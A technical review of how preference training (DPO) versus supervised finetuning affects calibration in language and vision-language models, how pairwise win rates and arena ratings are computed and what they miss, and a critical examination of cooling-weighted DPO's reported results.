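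DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. It multiplies both pushes by $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the modelled chance that the winner is preferred. But $a$ measures change from the reference model, so at the start of training it is 0.5 for every pair, and an absurd loser gets the same weight as a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the weight also falls too slowly as $a$ rises, leaving too much signal from unlikely losers when $a$ is between about 0.8 and 0.99. Their cooling weight is meant to remove this excess.

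Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in text-only Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from about −130 to −90. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and all the rephrasings became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the token that the model ranked first at every position in each preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes over the data).

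Their remedy is to run SFT on the losers as well as the winners, so that the losers are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Other answers then lost probability more slowly. With ChatGPT as judge, the model trained this way had its answers preferred on 47% of prompts before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, the share rose from 47% to 60%.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that pushing down rejected answers makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes a training method that limits the curvature. It calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability the "squeezing effect", while other papers call it likelihood displacement. This fall often occurs alongside a rise in the top answer's probability, but the rise is what increases confidence.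 *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws new answers from the current model in every round.

Ren and Sutherland tracked probabilities without checking which answers were right, so none of this yet shows how calibration changes. In the table, the top option is the same before and after the step, so accuracy doesn't change while confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.71. That rise makes a model that is right 60% of the time overconfident by 11 points, but it reduces the underconfidence of a model that is right 75% of the time from 15 points to 4. Squeezing therefore won't harm calibration if the model starts out underconfident enough.

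### Comparisons in text-only models

The cleanest comparison is in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which trains one text-only model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data in different ways. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The preferred answers in the DPO pairs were the SFT answers, so better answers in one dataset can't explain the difference between SFT and DPO.

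The losers were unusual, though. They were randomly chosen wrong options for classification tasks, and empty strings for GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). A pair with an empty loser rewards the model for answering at all and contains no example of a wrong answer. The experiment also used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which leaves the model freer to move away from its reference model than the common 0.1 does. Preference data with plausible losers might harm calibration less.

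Xiao, Hou and colleagues plot the ECE of Llama-3.1-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, after pretraining, after SFT, after DPO and after their own calibration repair. The DPO version was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.195 on multiple-choice questions. They measured their other three models (Vicuna-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B) only from the finished model onward, so those results don't show how much of the error came from preference training.

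Two details weaken the claim that poor calibration is a universal side effect of alignment. Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose these four models because their calibration was notably poor. They also tested the official Llama 3.1 release, but it was decently calibrated, so they chose a harder case instead. The range they report for aligned models, 0.142 to 0.201, therefore doesn't show what a typical aligned model would score.

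The paper classes Vicuna as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the appendix mentions only finetuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. If Vicuna never had a preference stage, its ECE of 0.142 is evidence that a model can be badly overconfident after SFT alone.

### Repairing an aligned model

To repair calibration, Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose calibration-aware finetuning (CFT), which is itself a kind of SFT. They train the aligned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and compute the loss only on the letter of the right answer. They explain that this greatly lowers confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises confidence in right ones.

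A second version, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raised accuracy much more. It adds a penalty for miscalibration. The program sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, works out the accuracy in each bin, trains the model's top probability towards that accuracy, and repeats. On test questions from the same three datasets, the results were:

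| Model | ECE, aligned | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy: aligned → CFT → RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% → 64% → 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% → 45% → 60% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% → 66% → 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% → 65% → 83% |

CFT had the lowest ECE on all four models and did not reduce accuracy. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, came within about 0.02 of CFT's ECE on three of the four. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training data didn't include, temperature scaling matched or beat CFT on two models. RCFT's large accuracy gains mostly did not carry over to that test. The Llama model gained 21 points on the datasets included in training and 2 on ARC-Challenge. CFT also seems to have kept most of what preference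 training had added. GPT-4 as judge preferred the CFT models' answers to those of the original aligned models on 46% to 62% of prompts.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain when calibration can be repaired by defining a threshold, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in what they call the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. They place the aligned and CFT models below the threshold and the RCFT models above it.

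The threshold can't be a limit on accuracy in general, because a model of any accuracy has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy. At most, the threshold describes what finetuning can achieve in a particular network, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues leave open how to find it.

Their own test of the trade-off is also less tidy than the theory. They varied $\lambda$, the weight of the calibration penalty in RCFT. For the Llama model:

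| $\lambda$ | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.154 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 83% |
| 1.8 | 0.018 | 44% |
| Penalty only | 0.0002 | 25% |

At the recommended penalty weight of 1, the model lost 6 points of accuracy compared with no penalty, and its ECE was no better. The results for OLMo and Mistral were much the same. Only Vicuna's ECE fell clearly at that weight, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy also fell, from 83% to 60%. A strong penalty does produce a very low ECE, but few users would accept the loss of accuracy.

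Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, test CFT against a new method on the same four models. Several of them also worked on the CFT paper. Their complaint about temperature scaling is that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. Their method, CALM, gives every token $k$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_k$ and its own offset $l_k$, and adjusts these settings during finetuning. Training is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another:

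$$\max_{\tau,\,l}\ \text{average entropy on held-out questions}, \quad \text{with the weights } \theta \text{ minimising the SFT loss under } \tau, l$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The outer problem makes predictions less peaked, and the inner one keeps the model good at its task. Solving the two problems together exactly would require second derivatives of the loss over billions of weights, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation that needs only first derivatives. The outer problem doesn't need right answers, but it assumes the model is overconfident, since raising the entropy of an underconfident model would make its calibration worse.

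In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues finetuned the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions:

| Model | ECE, aligned | Temperature scaling | CFT | CALM | Accuracy: aligned → CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 67% → 64% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 45% → 45% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 60% → 59% |
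| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 60% → 52% |

CALM had the lowest ECE on three models, but one of them, Mistral, lost 8 points of accuracy. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. When the training and test questions came from the same source, temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models.

CFT did surprisingly badly, leaving calibration on Vicuna and OLMo worse than before. Even with matching training and test questions, its ECE was near 0.24 on every model, several times what Xiao, Hou and colleagues had reported. The two papers used different question sets and training settings, which may explain the gap, but for now CFT's success looks fragile. The result also counts against the simple rule that more SFT restores calibration, since CFT is SFT on right answers.

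Jin and colleagues also had the models answer trivia questions in free text, and measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers. Without any repair, the Llama model's ECE was 0.051 and Mistral's was 0.074, far below their multiple-choice values. Vicuna's was higher, at 0.142. Both the questions and the kind of confidence changed, so the lower values can't be attributed entirely to either change. Still, an aligned model that looks very overconfident when it chooses a letter may be fairly well calibrated when it answers in its own words.

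### Evidence from models that take images

Very few studies directly compare SFT and DPO in VLMs. Zhang and colleagues make their calibration claim about a new loss on one model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The broader question depends on how the SFT and DPO baselines compare, and a single study of one model can't settle it. Most papers that apply DPO to VLMs measure hallucination and benchmark accuracy but not confidence.

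*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked a range of VLMs to state their confidence. Most were overconfident, and instruction-tuned models tended to have a higher ECE than models trained for visual reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. These models differ in size, data and architecture as well as in their finetuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

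Wang, Li and Wei (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* that supervised training with images can also harm CLIP's calibration. Prompt tuning learns only the prompt that goes with each class name and leaves the network unchanged. With the usual supervised loss, it made CLIP overconfident on classes not seen during tuning. Methods that kept CLIP closer to its original state avoided this but left it underconfident on the classes used in tuning, because its accuracy on them had risen and its confidence had not. These results may not hold for VLMs that generate answers, because CLIP only picks from a list.

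*VL-Calibration* is the most thorough attempt to train calibrated confidence into generative VLMs. Xiao, Xu and Gan start from the observation that a VLM can fail in two ways: it can misread the image, or it can read the image correctly and reason badly. Their models describe the image and state a confidence in the description, then reason and state a confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

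$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{see}}\,c_{\text{reason}}}{c_{\text{see}} + c_{\text{reason}}}$$

With scores of 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, this gives 0.45, whereas a plain average would give 0.6. The lower score counts for more, which makes sense because a failure in either seeing or reasoning can make the answer wrong.

Training uses GRPO with a reward in three parts:

$$R = \lambda_1\, o \;-\; \lambda_2\,(c - o)^2 \;-\; \lambda_3\,(c_{\text{see}} - s)^2$$

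Here $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. The third needs a target $s$ for the visual confidence, but no dataset records whether a model has seen an image correctly. Xiao, Xu and Gan build a substitute from two measurements. They mask 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities change, since a description that hardly depends on the image is probably a guess. They also measure the entropy of the tokens in the description. The target is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the entropy is low. They had another VLM judge 1,500 image descriptions, and the target separated right ones from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which makes it a useful but noisy signal. A further adjustment makes penalties up to 10% larger for tokens with low visual certainty and up to 10% smaller for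 tokens with high certainty.

The training set had 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The thirteen benchmarks consisted of:

- six tests of mathematics and geometry (DynaMath, Geo3K, MathVerse, MathVision, MathVista and WeMath)
- one of logic (LogicVista)
- two that depend heavily on the image (CLEVR and a version of MathVerse)
- four that mix subjects (A-OKVQA, MMK12, MMMU-Pro and ViRL-39K, which also supplied the training problems)

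The averages for two sizes of Qwen3-VL were:

| | 4B: before | Best rival | *VL-Calibration* | 8B: before | Best rival | *VL-Calibration* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.171 | 0.071 |
| AUROC | 0.524 | 0.694 | 0.763 | 0.553 | 0.670 | 0.764 |
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |

The paper's text gives 0.204 for the ECE of the untrained 8B model, but its thirteen individual results average 0.401. The method also worked on the 30B Qwen3-VL and on InternVL3.5-4B, with ECEs of 0.082 and 0.103. On CLEVR, however, the 4B model's ECE was already 0.025 and rose slightly to 0.035.

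Part of the improvement came from better answers. The untrained 4B model was overconfident at nearly every level, so a 21-point gain in accuracy with no change in confidence could have produced about 0.21 of the 0.32 drop in its ECE. The rise in AUROC is harder to explain this way and suggests that the confidence values became more informative. Most of the drop in ECE also came without the visual part. An earlier method that rewards accuracy and a single stated confidence lowered the 4B model's ECE to 0.167. Splitting the confidence in two without a target for the visual part barely changed this, at 0.164. Adding the target lowered it to 0.121, and adjusting for uncertain tokens lowered it to 0.098.

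Before training, the 4B model's confidence depended little on the images. When Xiao, Xu and Gan removed the images from DynaMath, which made its problems unanswerable, the model still stated an average confidence of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when it could see them. After training, its average confidence was 0.22 without the images and 0.83 with them.

Xiao, Xu and Gan don't compare SFT with DPO, but they find that training on rewards can greatly improve the calibration of a VLM's stated confidence if the reward scores that confidence. The same may be true of preference pairs, since LACIE, a text-only method they mention, uses DPO to improve calibration. The harm in ordinary DPO may therefore come largely from pairs and labels that don't reflect whether the model's confidence was justified.

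### What carries over from text to images

The arithmetic of squeezing also applies to VLMs, because they use a softmax to turn logits into probabilities for every token. Adding an image to the prompt doesn't change the DPO loss either, so when each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Both are reasons to expect VLMs to be overconfident after DPO, particularly when the rejected responses were already unlikely.

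The size of the effect in VLMs is less certain. Xiao, Hou and colleagues and Jin and colleagues tested their repairs only on text, and no one has tested whether aligned VLMs collapse on to one letter in multiple-choice questions about images. A VLM's errors come partly from its visual encoder, which often stays frozen during finetuning, so DPO could raise the language model's confidence in its answer without improving the visual information behind it.

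A direct test would take several VLMs at the SFT stage and train two versions of each for the same number of additional steps, one with SFT on the preferred responses and the other with DPO on the full preference pairs. It would report the ECE and AUROC of both versions before and after temperature scaling. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) includes a useful control for testing a new loss. Its text-only experiments on Mistral-7B compare a calibrated variant of DPO with ordinary DPO that continues from the same checkpoint on the same extra data. Without that control, an improvement might come from the extra data rather than the loss.

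## What does a pairwise win rate measure?

To compute a pairwise win rate, an evaluator gives two models the same prompts, for example an image with a question, and collects an answer from each. A judge, which may be a person or an AI model, compares the two answers to each prompt and gives a verdict of win, loss or tie. If the first model has $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses, the usual formula is

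$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{W + T + L}$$

Suppose a VLM trained with a new loss is compared with an SFT-only model on 200 prompts and gets 90 wins, 40 ties and 70 losses. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, its win rate is (90 + 20)/200, or 55%, and the SFT-only model's is 45%. A win rate of 50% then means that a model wins as often as it loses. Evaluators who treat ties differently get different win rates from the same verdicts.

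The formula estimates an average over all the answers that the two models might have written. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define that average as

$$\text{win rate of } A \text{ against } B = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim B}\,\big[P(\text{the judge prefers } y \text{ to } y' \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers drawn from models A and B. A win rate therefore depends on both models, the set of prompts and the judge. A 90% win rate against a weak opponent may be less impressive than 55% against a strong one.

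Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, in a certain sense, win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support. They require the score to have two properties. If there is one prompt and each model has a single fixed answer to it, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the first model's answer. If prompts or answers vary, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. Only averages of $h(P)$ have both properties, where $P$ is the probability in the square brackets above and $h$ is any strictly increasing function.

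The choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a judge compares two models with the same opponent on two prompts. It prefers model A's answer with probability 0.6 on both prompts, and model B's with probability 0.95 on one and 0.2 on the other. The ordinary win rates are 60% for A and 57.5% for B. With $h(P) = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, A averages 0.41 and B averages 0.78. The proof also assumes that the judge's preferences are the only evidence. An evaluator who knows the right answers can also measure accuracy and calibration.

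### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict doesn't record how much better the winning answer was. Suppose the opponent's caption for the photograph of four planes is "Six planes in the sky". One model writes "Six planes in a clear blue sky", which adds a true detail but keeps the wrong count. Another writes "Four planes in a clear blue sky", which adds the same detail and corrects the count. A judge could reasonably prefer both captions to the opponent's, and each model would get one win.

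This happens in real results too. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, had GPT-4o compare the answers of many VLMs with those of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 500 image prompts. The judge used a five-step scale. For two of the models, the verdicts were:

| Model | Much better | Better | Tie | Worse | Much worse | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54 | 99 | 47 | 228 | 72 | 35.3% |
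| Gemini Pro Vision | 80 | 83 | 27 | 167 | 143 | 35.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini Pro Vision have identical win rates, but Gemini Pro Vision had about twice as many clear losses. It also had more clear wins. Lu and colleagues report another score that counts a clear win or loss twice as much as a slight one, and Claude 3 Haiku is ahead on it, at −16.5 against −21.0. This difference would matter to a user who mainly wants to avoid very bad answers.

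A win rate also doesn't show whether either answer was good. If the judge rewards being closer to the truth, "six planes" can beat "nine planes" when both are wrong, and two wrong answers can tie just as two right ones can. Lu and colleagues also ran WildVision-Arena, a public website where people compared VLMs, and let users vote that both answers were bad. Users did so in 1,326 of 8,076 votes, about one in six, and chose an ordinary tie in 979. Counting both kinds of vote as ties hides how often both models failed.

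A win rate also doesn't show why judges preferred an answer. One judge may choose "Four planes" because the count is right, while another chooses a wrong caption because it is longer and more vivid. In *VisionArena* (2025), a dataset of 230,000 conversations between users and VLMs, some models drop sharply in rank once the analysis controls for style. A model's win rate can therefore rise because its writing style changed, with no change in how well it interprets images.

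### From pairs to a ranking

A paper that compares an SFT-only model, a DPO model and a new method can report the win rate for each of the three pairs directly. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, some of which may never be compared. The solution is to give each model a rating, choosing the ratings that best fit all the verdicts.

The Bradley-Terry model, which the DPO loss applies to answers, can do this for whole models. Public leaderboards usually put the scores on the scale of Elo ratings, a system known from chess:

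$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$. Equal ratings imply a 50% chance, a 100-point lead implies 64%, and a 400-point lead implies 91%. The 55% win rate in the example above corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

Elo's original method updates the ratings after each comparison:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S - E)$$

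$S$ is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss), $E$ is the chance of winning that the old ratings implied, and $K$ scales the change in rating. With $K = 32$, a model rated 1200 gains about 8 points if it beats one rated 1000 but drops about 24 if it loses. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, which makes sense for chess players who improve over time but not for models that stay the same.

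Lu and colleagues therefore fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that made the recorded votes most likely. The model does not allow ties, so they duplicated every vote and counted half of the tied votes as wins for one side and half for the other.

Their website, WildVision-Arena, collected its votes over 102 days. A user uploaded an image and chatted about it with two models, voted for the better response, and then saw which models had written them. In 1,440 of the votes, the models were not anonymous. By 29 May 2024, the leaderboard had 22 models. GPT-4o led with 1235 points, followed by GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, with 1132. The lowest-rated model had 827.

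Giving each model a single rating is a strong simplification. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C about 78% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath point out. Real judgments may not fit this pattern. In WildVision-Arena, GPT-4o's 103-point lead over GPT-4V implies that it should win 64% of their comparisons, but it won 77%. GPT-4o had only 434 comparisons across all opponents, so chance may explain some of the difference.

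A rating also averages over whatever users happened to ask. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, an open VLM, was 48 points ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet on requests for descriptions but 20 points behind on recognising things in images. Overall it was 15 points ahead, and a different mix of questions could have reversed the order.

Users' preferences can also differ from benchmark accuracy. CogVLM, another open VLM, scored 32.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 50.2%. Yet CogVLM had a slightly higher arena rating, 1016 against 1002. Many arena users asked about games and films rather than college subjects, so CogVLM's higher rating doesn't mean that they preferred wrong answers.

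### Public vision arenas since WildVision

The Vision Arena is now the largest public comparison of VLMs. It is part of a voting site that has been called Chatbot Arena, LMArena and Arena. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, published its first image leaderboard in June 2024, with 17,429 votes on nine models. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) had 532,681 votes on 79 models by October 2025, and Arena (2026) had 694,202 votes on 102 models by 13 March 2026. Arena still listed vision among its leaderboards in November 2026.

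Leaderboard ranks can make small differences look large. In the March 2026 table, the top model had a rating of 1288 and the tenth had 1245, which implies that the top model would win only about 56% of comparisons between the two. Even with more than 13,000 votes on the top model, its true rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth.

The ratings are also no longer a plain summary of wins and losses. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for each bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry fit. For the left-hand position, this amounts to

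$$P(\text{left beats right}) = \sigma(s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}} + b)$$

where $b$ is a number estimated from the votes. If $b$ were 0.2, the left-hand answer would win 55% of the time between two equally good models. Without the correction, the fit could attribute part of this advantage to the models themselves.

### Judged win rate and likelihood ranking

Some authors also use "win rate" for the share of existing preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure requires no new answers or verdicts. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call it ranking accuracy and distinguish it from reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher log-ratio.

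An invented example shows how far apart the three numbers can be. A preference pair about the planes has "four" as the winner and "six" as the loser, and DPO changes the model's probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Reference model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "Four" (preferred) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Six" (rejected) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

"Four" has gained probability and "six" has lost some, so reward accuracy on this pair is 100%. Ranking accuracy is 0% because "six" is still more likely than "four". For the judged win rate, suppose that both models sample their answers, and that the judge prefers right answers to wrong ones and calls everything else a tie. The DPO model then wins 24% of comparisons against the reference model, loses 14% and ties 62%, for a win rate of 55%. If both models always gave their most likely answer, they would write "six" every time and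 the win rate would be 50%.

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of text-only models, which is the share of pairs in which a model ranks the preferred answer first. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these, four well-known models scored only 40% to 42%. Length explains part of this, because preferred answers are often longer and a longer text has a lower probability. Correcting for length raised the scores to 53% or 54%, still close to the 50% expected by chance.

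These results are hard to reconcile with the preference collapse that Xiao, Hou and colleagues blame for overconfidence. A model with preference collapse would favour the majority's preferred answer even more strongly than people do, so it would have to rank that answer first. In these datasets, models often rank it lower. The preference-collapse explanation may still hold for the log-ratios.

DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking because its loss can fall a long way before the order changes. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, which can easily happen with long texts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.31 before the two answers are equally likely. At a loss of 0.40, the rejected answer is still about 18 times as likely. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on a dataset of human preferences.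 When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs.

Even quantities based on the same log-ratios can disagree. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) continued DPO on different parts of a text-only dataset. With one part, the average margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing on test pairs while the loss on those pairs began to rise. They explain that a few margins became very large while many others shrank. The paper reports its main results as judged win rates, and a growing average margin could not have replaced them.

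Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with judged win rate. They saved versions of Pythia 2.8B during DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to prompts from the training data. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. In a second experiment, they varied how strongly the loss depended on the reference model. The two measures moved together more closely when that dependence was stronger.

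Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margin too far damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. Likelihood ranking can't detect this damage because it only scores texts that someone else has already written. Zhang and Ranganath similarly object that the model may almost never produce the answers in a fixed dataset, so ranking them correctly is weak evidence of the quality of the answers users will see.

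## How do new methods compare with supervised-only and DPO baselines?

Cooling-weighted DPO is a useful test case because its claimed gains cover both calibration and win rates, compared with both supervised finetuning (SFT) and plain DPO. Zhang, Cai and colleagues first described the method in October 2025. Their 2026 paper, *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, is the version that appeared at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Its results support the claim of better calibration than plain DPO, although important details are missing. They don't establish better calibration than ordinary SFT, and the main text contains no win rates.

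### The two stages of cooling-weighted DPO

The first stage is a modified form of SFT. Each example has a good caption $y^+$ and a bad caption $y^-$ for the same image, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C + \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

with both log-probabilities averaged over a batch. The number $C$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues explain that the second term keeps enough probability on bad captions to stop the model from becoming overconfident.

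The formula does the opposite by capping the probability of bad captions. With $C = 4$, the penalty applies when bad captions typically have a probability above about 0.018, and training reduces the penalty by making them less likely. Below that level the penalty is zero, so it doesn't stop the probability from falling further. To do that, the penalty would have to apply when bad captions became too unlikely.

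The caption of the paper's overview diagram describes a different procedure from the formula, in which image captions with minor errors help form a smoothed training signal. That would resemble the remedy of Ren and Sutherland, who ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. The measured effect also fits the diagram better than it fits the formula. In a test on about 85,000 examples from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, the entropy of the model's predictions fell steeply under ordinary SFT but stayed higher under the modified version. Anyone repeating the method would need to check which loss the code uses.

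The second stage is DPO with a cooling weight $w$ on the loser's log-ratio:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - w\,h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the losing caption, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which a loser counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how gradual the transition is. With a floor of −3 and $\tau$ of 1, a loser with an average of −1 (a probability of about 0.37 per token) gets a weight of 0.88, while one with an average of −5 (about 0.007 per token) gets 0.12. Giving easy losers less weight is meant to limit the squeezing effect.

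The weight also strengthens the push on the winner. Suppose the average log-probability of a ten-token losing caption has fallen from −3 to −5 during training, so that its log-ratio is −20, and the winner's log-ratio is 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO multiplies both pushes by only $0.10\beta$ because the pair is nearly learned. Cooling shrinks the loser's contribution to the margin, so the winner's multiplier rises to $0.39\beta$, while the loser's drops to about $0.05\beta$. For easy losers, the method therefore behaves more like SFT on the winning caption.

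Whether the cooling weight is low for an easy loser depends on how the loser is wrong. The losers that GPT-4o wrote differ only slightly from the winners. In the paper's example, "Two men are playing poker" becomes "Two women are playing poker". Suppose the model gives "women" a probability of 0.001 and each of the other five tokens, including the full stop, 0.9. The average log-probability is then −1.24, and the cooling weight is 0.85 with the settings above. The loser is hardly cooled, even though the model already gives the wrong word a very low probability, because the five likely tokens raise the average.

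### Captioning and benchmark scores

All the models in the main comparison are versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches several human-written ones, with more weight on distinctive phrases. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Model | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | NoCaps (CIDEr) | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 128.8 | 78.9 | 116.2 | 70.2% | 84.9% |
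| SFT | 136.5 | 83.2 | 120.4 | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| Plain DPO | 136.9 | 86.5 | 118.9 | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| OPA-DPO | 138.5 | 86.7 | 121.3 | 73.1% | 87.2% |
| Cooling-weighted DPO | 142.6 | 89.2 | 123.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |

OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues' method, runs SFT on corrected answers before DPO. Plain DPO scored below SFT on NoCaps, MMMU and MMBench. Zhang and colleagues' new method had the highest score in every column, but they don't report how much the five runs varied. Their abstract gives a gain of 2.4 points on MMMU, which doesn't match the method's lead over any baseline. The figure probably comes from COCO, where the method's score of 142.6 is 2.4% higher than a reinforcement-learning baseline's 139.2.

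The main table can't separate the effects of the two stages. Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, and its COCO scores can be combined with their other results in a grid:

| First stage | No second stage | Plain DPO | Cooling-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 136.5 | 136.9 | 138.9 |
| Modified SFT | 140.7 | 137.2 or 141.5 | 142.6 |

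If plain DPO in the main comparison started from ordinary SFT and the runs used comparable data, the modified SFT stage alone accounts for 4.2 of the 6.1 points by which the full method beat ordinary SFT. That first stage therefore seems to matter more for captioning than the cooling weight the method is named after.

The cell with two values leaves the gain from cooling unclear, at either 5.4 points or about 1.1. The score of 137.2 comes from the calibration test, in which plain DPO reportedly started from the modified SFT model. The score of 141.5 comes from an ablation that fixed the cooling weight at "a constant (e.g., 0.7 or 1.0)", and at 1.0 the loss is plain DPO.

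The DPO model may have scored lower in the calibration test because it started from ordinary SFT, since its score of 137.2 is close to the 136.9 in the main table. The test's smaller training set of 10,000 examples seems a less likely explanation, because the new method scored 142.6 with both that set and the full dataset. If the DPO model did start from ordinary SFT, the difference in calibration may be partly due to the first stage.

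### The calibration test

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 simple examples from COCO for training and another 1,000 as a probe set. They then compared the models' output probabilities on the probe set before and after DPO:

| | Plain DPO | Cooling-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the starting model | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |
| Probability of the top token | often above 80% | about 50–60% |
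| ECE | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Plain DPO moved about three times as much probability as the new method, concentrated it on the top token and roughly doubled the ECE. This vision-language result matches what the text-only experiments would predict.

The main text doesn't give the number of bins, the unit of confidence or how correctness was judged. The reported top-token probabilities suggest that the unit may be the next token. If plain DPO's confidence was about 0.80 and it was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.25 implies that its top token was right about 55% of the time, which is a plausible rate for guessing the next word of a human-written caption.

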